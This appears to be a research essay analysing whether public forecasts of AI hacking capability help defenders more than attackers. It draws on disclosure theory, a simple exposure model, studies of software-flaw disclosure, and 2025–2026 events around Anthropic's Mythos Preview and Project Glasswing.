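Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and a general warning that any call or text may be fake can make them distrust true information too. A company can at least require staff to call back before making a large payment. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

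That conclusion does not carry over directly to forecasts, because a forecast lacks a method, which is most of what makes a research paper useful to attackers. Defenders lose something too, but how much depends on the defence they need. They hardly need the details if they can protect themselves with general measures, such as keeping backups and installing updates, but if they have to know exactly how an attack works, a forecast does little more than warn them. So forecasts probably favour defenders more often than research results do, but mainly where general measures work.

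### When is secrecy better?

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) reconciled the computer security experts' maxim "no security through obscurity" with "loose lips sink ships", a slogan taught to soldiers in the Second World War. Swire assessed how much a disclosure helps attackers separately from how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
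|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

A forecast that repeats a well-known trend belongs in the "public domain" category, since neither attackers nor defenders learn much from it. A company's forecast about its own unreleased models may belong under "information sharing", where both sides gain and the company has to think harder about whether to publish.

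Swire thought that secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers attacking a base may get only one attempt, so a hidden trap is likely to work. Hackers can easily probe a firewall or a popular program again and again, and learn from each attempt. The same reasoning applies to hiding a forecast. If criminals can test an AI model on real software every week, they will soon find out what it can do, and silence will help defenders very little. If each attempt is slow, expensive and likely to get the attacker arrested, as with a biological weapon, silence can help defenders for much longer.

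He also found that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many separate users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. An army can brief its own units in secret and order them to respond, but nobody can do that with every clinic and small business that runs old software, so a forecast meant for them more or less has to be public.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model only "semi-mathematical", because it ranks factors as high or low without numbers. The model can sort the easy cases but can't settle one where attackers and defenders both gain a lot. A critic on Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, rejected the comparison of physical and computer security altogether and called the paper's analogies worthless. Swire replied that managers and officials have to decide every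 day what to keep secret and need some common way to do it.

Shapiro and Siegel studied the narrower question of when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguished general information, such as data on power lines that analysts could search for unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information about a weakness the government already knows. A capability forecast is usually closer to general information, because it affects how both sides search.

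In Shapiro and Siegel's model of general information, a government and a terrorist group search the same finite set of targets. Releasing information speeds up both searches. If the terrorists keep looking, they may find a better target, but the government also has more time to find and defend it, so at some point they stop and attack the best target they have found. The government gains from openness if its side can find and fix weaknesses sufficiently faster than the terrorists can find them. Shapiro and Siegel think this is usually so, because a government can draw on all of a society's researchers.

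Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade fingerprint checks at the American border by degrading their prints. They also proposed scanning more fingers from anyone whose prints were poor. This would improve the checks even if terrorists knew exactly how the system worked, and the government began adopting a version of it. If officials had kept the data secret, the researchers could not have done the analysis.

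It's less clear that defenders have this advantage against AI hacking. Shapiro and Siegel had in mind terrorist groups with few analysts, whereas a criminal with a capable AI model can search a great deal of code. Defenders have the same models, but after finding a flaw they also have to repair it and get people to install the repair. The Times Leader's figures on slow patching suggest that they fall behind at this stage.

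Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off in publishing information about a specific target. Suppose there is a 60% chance that terrorists know about a weak power station and a 50% chance that an attack on it would succeed. If they attack whenever they know, the risk of a successful attack is 30%. Publishing raises the chance that they know to 90%, so it reduces the risk only if it leads the owner to cut the chance of success below about 33%. If there had been only a 10% chance that they knew before publication, the owner would have to cut the chance of success below about 6%. The same calculation applies to a forecast that names a particular kind of target, such as water pumps with a certain controller.

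Warning the owner privately may not resolve this trade-off, because owners suffer only part of the harm from an attack and may do too little to prevent it. When America's nuclear regulator revised the list of threats that power plants had to withstand, it left out some weapons because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Electricity companies began to take spare transformers seriously only after many articles had described the shortage. A public forecast can put the same pressure on software makers who would ignore a confidential one.

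Shapiro and Siegel also surveyed 186 American security officials. Of these, 97% said that resources for protection had grown since 2000, and 79% said that terrorists had learned more about possible targets. Both changes favour openness in the model, yet 67% of the officials reported more secrecy. Fear of blame may explain part of this, since 40% gave "a lot" of weight to the political backlash that could follow if terrorists attacked a target that officials had released information about. But the officials were all alumni of one training programme, and their opinions don't show whether secrecy prevented any attacks.

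### How much preparation makes up for a faster attack?

None of these frameworks specifies how much preparation a forecast must prompt to justify publishing it when it also speeds up attackers. A small model with invented inputs can at least show what that amount depends on.

Suppose attackers will get a new hacking tool in month 18, or in month 15 if somebody publishes a forecast of it. Owners working at a steady rate need 12 months to harden the systems they can fix. They can never fix the other 30%, perhaps because the manufacturers have gone out of business. Exposure is the share of systems open to attack each month, added up from when attackers get the tool to month 60. One unit is equivalent to every system being open for one month.

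If nobody publishes, owners start hardening when attacks begin, in month 18. The fixable 70% become steadily safer over the next year, which is equivalent to leaving them all open for six months. The other 30% stay open for the remaining 42 months. Total exposure is:

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 42 = 16.8

Publishing leaves the unfixable systems open for three extra months, which adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to exposure. But owners who heed the forecast start in month 0 and finish in month 12, before attackers have the tool. If a share h of owners does this, exposure falls by 0.7 × 6 × h = 4.2h. Publication therefore reduces exposure overall if h is more than 0.9 ÷ 4.2, or about 21%.

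More generally, let s be the number of months by which publication speeds up the attackers, u the share of systems that owners can't fix, and D the number of months that hardening takes. As long as owners who heed the forecast finish before the attackers arrive, the break-even share is:

h = 2us ÷ ((1 − u)D)

The table changes one input at a time. "None" means that publishing increases exposure even if every owner heeds the forecast.

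| Change to the example | Exposure added | Saved if all heed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Publication speeds attackers up by 1 month | 0.3 | 4.2 | 7% |
| by 6 months | 1.8 | 4.2 | 43% |
| by 12 months | 3.6 | 3.2 | none |
| Owners can't fix 10% of systems | 0.3 | 5.4 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 1.8 | none |
| Hardening takes 6 months | 0.9 | 2.1 | 43% |
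| 24 months | 0.9 | 7.2 | 12% |
| Attackers arrive in month 6, or month 3 with publication | 0.9 | 1.8 | 49% |
| Attacks go unnoticed for 6 months | 0.9 | 8.4 | 11% |
| Exposure counted to month 120 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 21% |

Who gains depends heavily on how much a forecast speeds attackers up and on the share of systems that owners can't fix. These correspond to two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, since attackers who would have known anyway hardly speed up, and a high unfixable share means no good solution exists. If more than two thirds of systems are unfixable, a forecast that speeds attackers up by three months can't do defenders more good than harm.

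Faster hardening makes publication harder to justify, because starting early saves owners less if they can catch up quickly after the first attack. Shevlane and Dafoe treat quick patches as a reason to disclose a flaw, but without disclosure defenders may not know that anyone is exploiting it, whereas in the model owners notice attacks at once. If attacks instead go unnoticed for six months, an early start saves twice as much and the break-even share falls to 11%.

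The end date doesn't affect the break-even share, because owners eventually fix every fixable system whether or not anyone publishes the forecast. In the earlier example of 1,200 break-ins, by contrast, a longer period favoured publication because preparation permanently lowered the number of attacks.

The 21% must be owners who prepare because of the forecast. If half of all owners would have prepared anyway, publication has a net benefit only if more than about 71% prepare with it. A forecaster who counts every well-prepared bank as a success will overestimate the benefit, since large banks tend to watch for such threats already.

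The model leaves out several things that could reverse its answer. For example, it assumes that attackers will certainly get the tool. Suppose instead that their chance is 80% if nobody publishes the forecast and 90% if somebody does, because publication draws in people who would never have tried otherwise. The break-even share then rises from 21% to 66%. A forecast can therefore do much more harm if it makes an uncertain capability more likely than if it only speeds up an inevitable one.

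Attackers may also move to whichever systems remain open. When Shapiro and Siegel consider several targets, they note that protecting one can send terrorists to another that the government values more. In the extreme case, a gang makes 100 break-ins a month regardless of how many systems are open. If 30% of systems can't be fixed, the gang never runs out of targets, so it makes 4,200 break-ins by month 60 if nobody publishes the forecast and 4,500 if somebody does, no matter how many owners act on it. Hardening would still help if the remaining targets were less valuable or took longer to break into.

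The model also assumes that all systems are equally important and that every attacker gets the tool on the same day. It leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Lohn, however, examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI will strengthen some of them and weaken others, with no single overall answer.

The model also assumes that hardening costs nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The model counts only the harm from waiting. An owner who spends a year preparing for a tool that never arrives has lost money and will probably be slower to heed the next forecast.

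## What happened when software flaws were made public?

The model above depends mainly on how much publication speeds up attackers and how many owners prepare because of it. Neither is easy to measure for a capability forecast. Software flaws are easier to study, because companies and researchers publish thousands of them a year on known dates, and sensors across the internet record many of the attacks that follow.

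A disclosed flaw is much more specific than a forecast. It is an existing mistake in one program, and the maker often has a patch ready. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) randomly sampled 328 flaws, and makers had released patches for about 160 of them on the day the flaws became public. People who read about a disclosed flaw learn where to attack or what to install, which they could not learn from a forecast.

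### Do makers patch published flaws sooner?

Supporters of "full disclosure", the practice of publishing a flaw at once whether or not a patch exists, argue that software makers delay repairs until the public knows. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues concluded in 2005, from the SecurityFocus database and the records of CERT/CC, an American disclosure centre, that early disclosure led makers to release patches sooner. They studied the effect of disclosure on patch releases again in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). A separate study from 2005 found that companies lost market value when flaws in their products became public.

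The blog Shape of Code (2016) replotted the patch data for flaws from 2001 to 2003 to show how many remained unrepaired over time. It questioned the common belief that publicity speeds up repairs. Simple comparisons of published and private flaws can mislead in either direction, because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they keep the most dangerous flaws private and software makers hurry to repair those, publicity will look useless even where it speeds up repairs.

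Theory hasn't settled the question either. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, note that two game-theory analyses reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would immediately follow disclosure. On balance, publicity probably leads software makers to release patches sooner, but the evidence is old and comes from cases where each maker's own product was named.

### Do attackers exploit published flaws more?

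Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it and can make an exploit cheaper to write, but it also leads users to protect themselves. Arora and colleagues put the attacker's decision into a simple model. Writing an exploit that costs C is worthwhile if

C < κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c)

Here κ is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, ρ the value of each success, n the share of computers with the flaw, θ the share of those computers that users have patched, and c the cost of each attempt.

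Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at $1 each, 20% of computers have the flaw, and each break-in is worth $50. If no one has installed a patch, the attacks would earn $9,000, so writing an exploit for $10,000 would lose money. Then the maker releases a patch, attackers study it, and the cost of writing an exploit falls to $3,000. Writing one is now profitable until 60% of users have installed the patch, and attackers who already have one can profit from using it until 90% have. A patch can therefore set off attacks on a flaw that attackers had ignored, and the attacks fade as users install it.

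To find out what attackers did, the researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded the traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and compared it with the known signatures of attacks on the 328 flaws in their study. They found attacks on only 44 of the flaws.

One of the paper's estimates compares changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret, and concludes that publication adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day. This figure appears to rest on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper records this as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the paper's averages gives about 0.27, nearly all of which comes from a single drop in attacks on secret flaws after the first period. The same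 correction reduces the reported benefit of patching a known flaw from 0.48 fewer attacks a day to roughly zero.

The researchers put more trust in a regression that allows for lasting differences between flaws. In it, a flaw published without a patch attracted about 0.11 more attacks per computer per day than a secret one, and a flaw published with a patch attracted about another 0.17. The margins of error are wide enough that publication alone may have had no effect.

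Their data on timing are more useful. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication for flaws that had a patch, compared with 40 days for flaws that didn't. This is probably because a patch shows attackers where the mistake was. Software makers may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted to use, which would produce the same pattern.

Honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Bilge and Dumitras instead used records from 11 million real computers running Symantec's security software, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. On average, attackers had 312 days before a flaw became public. They mostly attacked few targets in that time. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks appeared on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and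 100,000.

The upper end of that range probably overstates the effect of disclosure. For the period before disclosure, the researchers counted downloads of files later identified as malicious. For the period after, they counted antivirus detections, so part of the jump may come from the change of method. The starting numbers were also tiny, so an increase from one attacked computer to 1,000 would be a thousandfold rise. The study also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret.

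Some of the rise is surely real. The researchers saw far more distinct malicious files after disclosure, and they think other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. Disclosure seems to have ended a long period in which a few attackers could use a flaw unnoticed, and begun one in which many attackers used it but up-to-date antivirus programs could usually detect them. A defence company whose files spies have been reading for ten months gains a lot from this change, but a school that never updates its computers is worse off.

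In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Ransbotham and Mitra compared full disclosure of software flaws with coordinated disclosure, which they call "limited". They used a log of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. They also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same.

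In their summary for the LSE Business Review, the two researchers infer from the attackers' behaviour that full disclosure also led defenders to act sooner, so that attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The same number of attacks can also do more harm if they come earlier, so full disclosure does no extra harm only if it brings protection forward as much as it brings attacks forward. If 100 attacks come when 10% of firms have protected themselves, about 90 will succeed, but if they come a month later, when 70% have, only about 30 will.

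Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. The paper suggests that attackers may choose to attack when security staff have too much to deal with.

### How soon do attacks begin now?

Attackers have become much faster since those studies. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its maker released a patch. The average was one day before the patch in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

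Mandiant concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out, but its average time from patch to exploitation, minus seven days, doesn't show how often this happens. The average would be the same if attackers started exploiting nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The figures come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, so they probably overstate how quickly ordinary criminals exploit flaws.

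Other companies count different things, as the table shows.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time from patch release to first exploitation | −7 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 (2026), a security company | Newly disclosed flaws with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 and confirmed exploitation | 146 in 2025, up from 71 |
| VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation | Share of a year's new flaws that somebody publicly reports as exploited | About 1% |
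| Bilge and Dumitras | Share of exploited flaws first attacked within 30 days of disclosure, leaving out zero-days | 42% for 2008–2011 |

The VulnCheck figure comes second-hand from FedTech's *How Does AI Affect Cyber Resilience for Federal Agencies?* (2026), which says it fits VulnCheck's earlier data. Rapid7 also reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the American government's list of exploited flaws fell in 2025. But officials may add a flaw to the list well after the first attack.

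None of these figures gives the share of flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure. An older study, which Bilge and Dumitras describe, comes closer, finding that 15% of flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007 with a known exploit had one by the day of disclosure. But it counted exploits in public archives, and many of those are demonstrations that nobody used in an attack.

The newer figures are compatible with one another. Attackers ignore nearly all flaws but exploit the few they want much sooner than before. The first attacks on those few came before publication, so publication can't have prompted them. That weakens the case for keeping such a flaw quiet, although publication can still bring in other attackers. Attackers' speed also matters less for owners who are slow to patch anyway. FedTech argues that flaws with an available patch probably pose more risk overall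 than zero-days, because some customers leave them open for years even after repeated reminders. All these figures describe the period before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, a program that many organisations use to run their own email. Attacks had begun by early January, and Microsoft attributed the first ones to Hafnium, a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The security company ESET soon counted at least ten groups exploiting the flaws. Several had started in the last days before the patches, so the announcement can't have prompted them. Others started after the patches were released and anyone could study them.

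It is still unclear why several groups began exploiting the flaws within days of one another. They may have found the flaws independently, obtained the exploit from other attackers, or learned of the flaws from somebody who knew a patch was coming. A leak would be the most worrying of these for coordinated disclosure, because it works only if the people told early keep the flaws secret.

Attackers who expect a flaw to become public have a reason to use it quickly. An undisclosed flaw loses value once people know about it, and some buyers of exploits pay in instalments that stop if the flaw is patched. Bilge and Dumitras report that in the two weeks before one flaw was disclosed, someone sent 15 organisations the exploit file used in the 2011 attack on the security company RSA. They also mention the Witty worm of 2004, which spread less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed. Some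 people suspected that its author had kept a working exploit in reserve until the patch was about to be released. As the researchers say, these are anecdotes, and they don't show how common such behaviour is.

In 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, in much the same way. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used the flaws before the late-July patches and three more used them afterwards. One group used them to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

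### A public forecast of attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, is a public forecast of which flaws attackers will use. For each catalogued flaw, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a probability that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates the scores from factors such as the type of flaw, the software it affects and whether exploit code is already public. FIRST updates the scores daily, and anyone, including attackers, can download them.

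The scores exist because few organisations can fix every flaw promptly. Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, attackers will use ten of them, and its staff have time to fix 100. If the staff choose at random, they will fix one of the ten on average. If eight of the ten are among the 100 flaws with the highest scores, the staff will fix all eight by fixing those 100.

Attackers might avoid flaws with high EPSS scores because defenders will patch those first, or they might use the scores to choose which flaws to attack. No published study appears to have measured whether they do either. Many security products display the scores, so defenders clearly look at them, but there seems to be no good evidence that publishing them has sped up patching or reduced break-ins.

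The accuracy of EPSS forecasts doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because EPSS predicts attempts to exploit a flaw, whether or not they succeed. Automated attacks can continue long after owners have patched their computers, so a warning can prevent almost all the harm and the forecast can still be correct. EPSS therefore avoids most of the penalty that a scoring rule imposes when a warning prevents the predicted outcome.

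FIRST could test the effect of publishing its scores by delaying them for a random sample of flaws. It could then compare these flaws with the rest on how fast owners patched them and how often attackers tried to use them. The delay would leave some owners without a useful warning for a while. An experiment like this is hardly possible with a one-off forecast about a new weapon.

### What carries over to capability forecasts

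People have been applying the customs of flaw disclosure to AI for years. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that writes text, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also borrowed from computer security. A student who had helped to reproduce the model told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, because software flaws often stay secret for only about a month. A month makes sense for a software flaw because the maker can usually write a patch in that time, but no comparable patch could stop people from being fooled by machine-written news.

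Figures for attacks after disclosure are also a poor guide to the effects of a forecast. A forecast gives attackers neither a target nor a method, so it should cause a much smaller surge in attacks than the surges Bilge and Dumitras measured, if it causes one at all. Defenders will probably also do less in response, because installing a named update is far easier than preparing for a tool that doesn't exist yet, and a forecast about everybody's software doesn't embarrass any single company into acting.

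Ransbotham and Mitra's result applies only partly to capability forecasts. Publicising a forecast may well make attacks start sooner, as full disclosure of software flaws did. In their data, attacks also stopped sooner after full disclosure, probably because owners could fix the flaw. An attacker with an AI tool that finds flaws can look for another one, so there is less reason to expect attacks to stop early after a forecast.

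Like an expected disclosure, a forecast could cause a rush of attacks before the predicted capability arrives. Anyone who holds a secret flaw and reads that AI will soon find such flaws cheaply learns that theirs may not stay secret for long, so the sensible response is to use or sell it now. These attackers would not need the predicted capability, or learn anything about hacking from the forecast. The break-even model above leaves them out, because in it attackers can do nothing until they have the tool.

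A forecast that persuades every software maker to search its old code at once may also lead them all to publish patches in the same few months. Owners would then have more updates than they could install, and attackers would have more patches to study. Ransbotham and Mitra found that full disclosure helped attackers most during busy periods. Makers could reduce this risk by searching early and spreading out the less urgent repairs, which is easier if the forecast gives them plenty of notice.

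## What followed the public forecasts of AI hacking ability in 2025 and 2026?

AI companies and governments have published several forecasts about AI hacking since late 2025, so there is now some direct evidence of what happens afterwards. This evidence is hard to interpret, partly because some of the publications also demonstrated hacking ability. Anthropic also gave a group of defenders a powerful hacking model at about the time it announced the model to the public, so the repairs that followed could be a response to the access or to the announcement.

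### Forecasts and demonstrations

OpenAI's December 2025 warning about its coming models was a forecast. The UK AI Security Institute's doubling times were demonstrations, since they described what existing models could do. The institute followed its research on AI attacks with advice on using AI for defence, in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, announced on 7 April 2026, lists software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The makers had already patched these flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. Anthropic also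 forecast that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

Anthropic withheld the model from public release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

Independent tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that it solved 73% of the UK institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

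On 2 June Anthropic made a more precise forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The paper contains no figures, and CyberScoop noted that the agencies did not cite classified sources either. The agencies told leaders to patch faster and replace unsupported systems, and admitted that this advice was not new.

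In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach "critical" cyber risk, the level above "high". More than 100 organisations also issued a warning that month.

| Date | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI's warning about its coming models | Forecast |
| From February 2026 | The UK institute's doubling times | Demonstration |
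| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview | Demonstration and forecast |
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic's estimate of when rivals would catch up | Forecast |
| 22 June 2026 | The Five Eyes statement | Forecast |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's notice about Astra, and the warning by more than 100 organisations | Forecasts |

Anthropic's June estimate is the easiest of these forecasts to check, because it gives a period and a standard of comparison. The Five Eyes agencies' forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because there is no exact point at which AI will have "transformed" hacking.

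### How defenders responded

Anthropic reported in its 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good, but outside security firms checked some of the model's results on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the reported flaws are serious. The partners' total of 10,000 may also be too high, depending on how carefully they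 checked.

Repairs came more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 (14%). Part of the delay was normal, because Anthropic usually allows 90 days for a fix and had only recently sent many of the reports. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

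Large software makers have since released fixes at record rates. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for Chrome on computers between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 4,265 flaws that require users to install an update, up from 1,209, and Oracle released 3,561 fixes, up from 1,379.

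It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of what Anthropic's partners reported finding in one month. Most of the partners' findings were still secret, and companies that run software on their own servers often fix it without publishing anything.

Owners still have to install these fixes. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites a 2026 industry report in which the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. That report covers attacks in 2025, so it can't show whether the warnings of 2026 led anyone to install patches faster.

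Some owners have no fix to install. In India, about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktop computers in September came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only if the user joins an extended update programme. When attackers disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets in October, the manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of the failed systems were older models that no longer received patches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. In the break-even model, a large share of such systems makes a public forecast much harder to justify.

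### Was it the news or the model?

Mosk's study comes closest to separating the effect of the announcement from the effect of access to the model. It compares 13 organisations that had Mythos Preview with technology firms in China and Russia, which could read the announcement but could not use the model because Anthropic's rules excluded them. Relative to the excluded firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported.

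The timing also suggests that using the model increased disclosures more than news of it did. Disclosures by firms with access nearly doubled in March, when launch partners were already using Mythos Preview but Anthropic had not yet announced it. By June these firms were disclosing more than four times their 2025 average.

The announcement alone therefore seems to have led to few extra disclosures among firms that had only weaker models. It may still have helped in ways that a count of disclosed flaws doesn't capture. For example, a bank that reads about Mythos might install updates sooner or disconnect an old server. China's disclosure rules also differ from those elsewhere, although Mosk found no sign that they had become stricter around the launch.

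Firms outside China that were not among the 13 also disclosed more flaws, especially after Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. Some of these firms may have had access to the model, because Anthropic did not name every participant. Anthropic claims that its project prompted many other organisations to search their own code with publicly available models. Businesses used one of those models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but some of these businesses would presumably have done so without the announcement.

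Some independent researchers, whom software makers pay for reporting flaws, had worked only on the code of firms with access. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, probably because they now had to compete with Mythos for the same discoveries. Companies without the model therefore gained something from their competitors having it.

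Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk also found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points after the launch, relative to the share for Chinese firms. Mosk concludes that defenders were finding and fixing more flaws before attackers could exploit them.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large firms outside China. For example, if firms disclose 2,800 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the exploited share falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. Attackers might never have found the extra flaws, but fixing them could still prevent attacks once attackers have better tools.

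Doubling the number of published flaws could have given attackers many more to exploit, but there is no sign that it did, which is also reassuring. However, a modest change in either direction would be hard to detect, because Mosk's averages imply that attackers exploited at most about seven flaws a month across the 13 organisations before the launch.

### How governments and rival laboratories reacted

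Officials reacted to Mythos within ten days. Mosk writes that the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of America's largest banks about the model, and that the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

Britain has since planned a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the National Cyber Security Centre named Mythos as an example of a model that could speed up existing threats. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has expressed concerns similar to those of Western authorities.

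In June the US Commerce Department ordered limits on foreign users of two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both worldwide, according to *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Reshape Cyber Risk in Months*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. An order like this may slow foreign attackers, but it also takes the models away from foreign defenders, and in this case American defenders lost them too. By 6 October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

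Restrictions on a model help for less time if others can copy it. On 8 September, the NSA and two other American agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

Anthropic's lead over its rivals was large at first. On ExploitBench, a test of how many attack goals a model can achieve by writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Both companies restrict risky uses of their public models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. OpenAI's August notice suggests that OpenAI was catching up quickly, perhaps faster than Anthropic had forecast in June. That does not show that the Mythos announcement sped OpenAI up, because OpenAI had already forecast in December that its models would keep improving at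 a similar rate.

### How attacks changed

On 22 September Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He gave no figures, but eight days later Google published some in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

Google's figures in the table come from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The table also includes counts by CISA, the American cyber security agency, and by Rapid7, whose latest results appear in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

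| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) |
| Google: exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (January to August) |
| Google: exploited flaws it rates high-risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 (January to August) |
| CISA: flaws it confirmed that hackers had used | 245 (full year) | 283 (by autumn) |
| Rapid7: newly exploited serious flaws per quarter | 36.5 | 43 (July to September) |

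By Google's count, attackers exploited about 70% more flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025, and four times as many high-risk ones. But disclosures also rose, and the share of each year's disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell from roughly 0.28% to 0.23%. The Rapid7 comparison is less certain because the company may not have counted both periods in the same way.

Most of the growth came from flaws that were not zero-days, which rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown mistake. Zero-days rose less, and much of their rise came in August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged about nine. Yearly totals also vary, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*).

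These increases can't all be a response to Mythos, since Google's averages for 2026 include the three months before the announcement. Google's example of a fast attack also came before the announcement. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google*, notes that American officials drew attention to the flaw in February.

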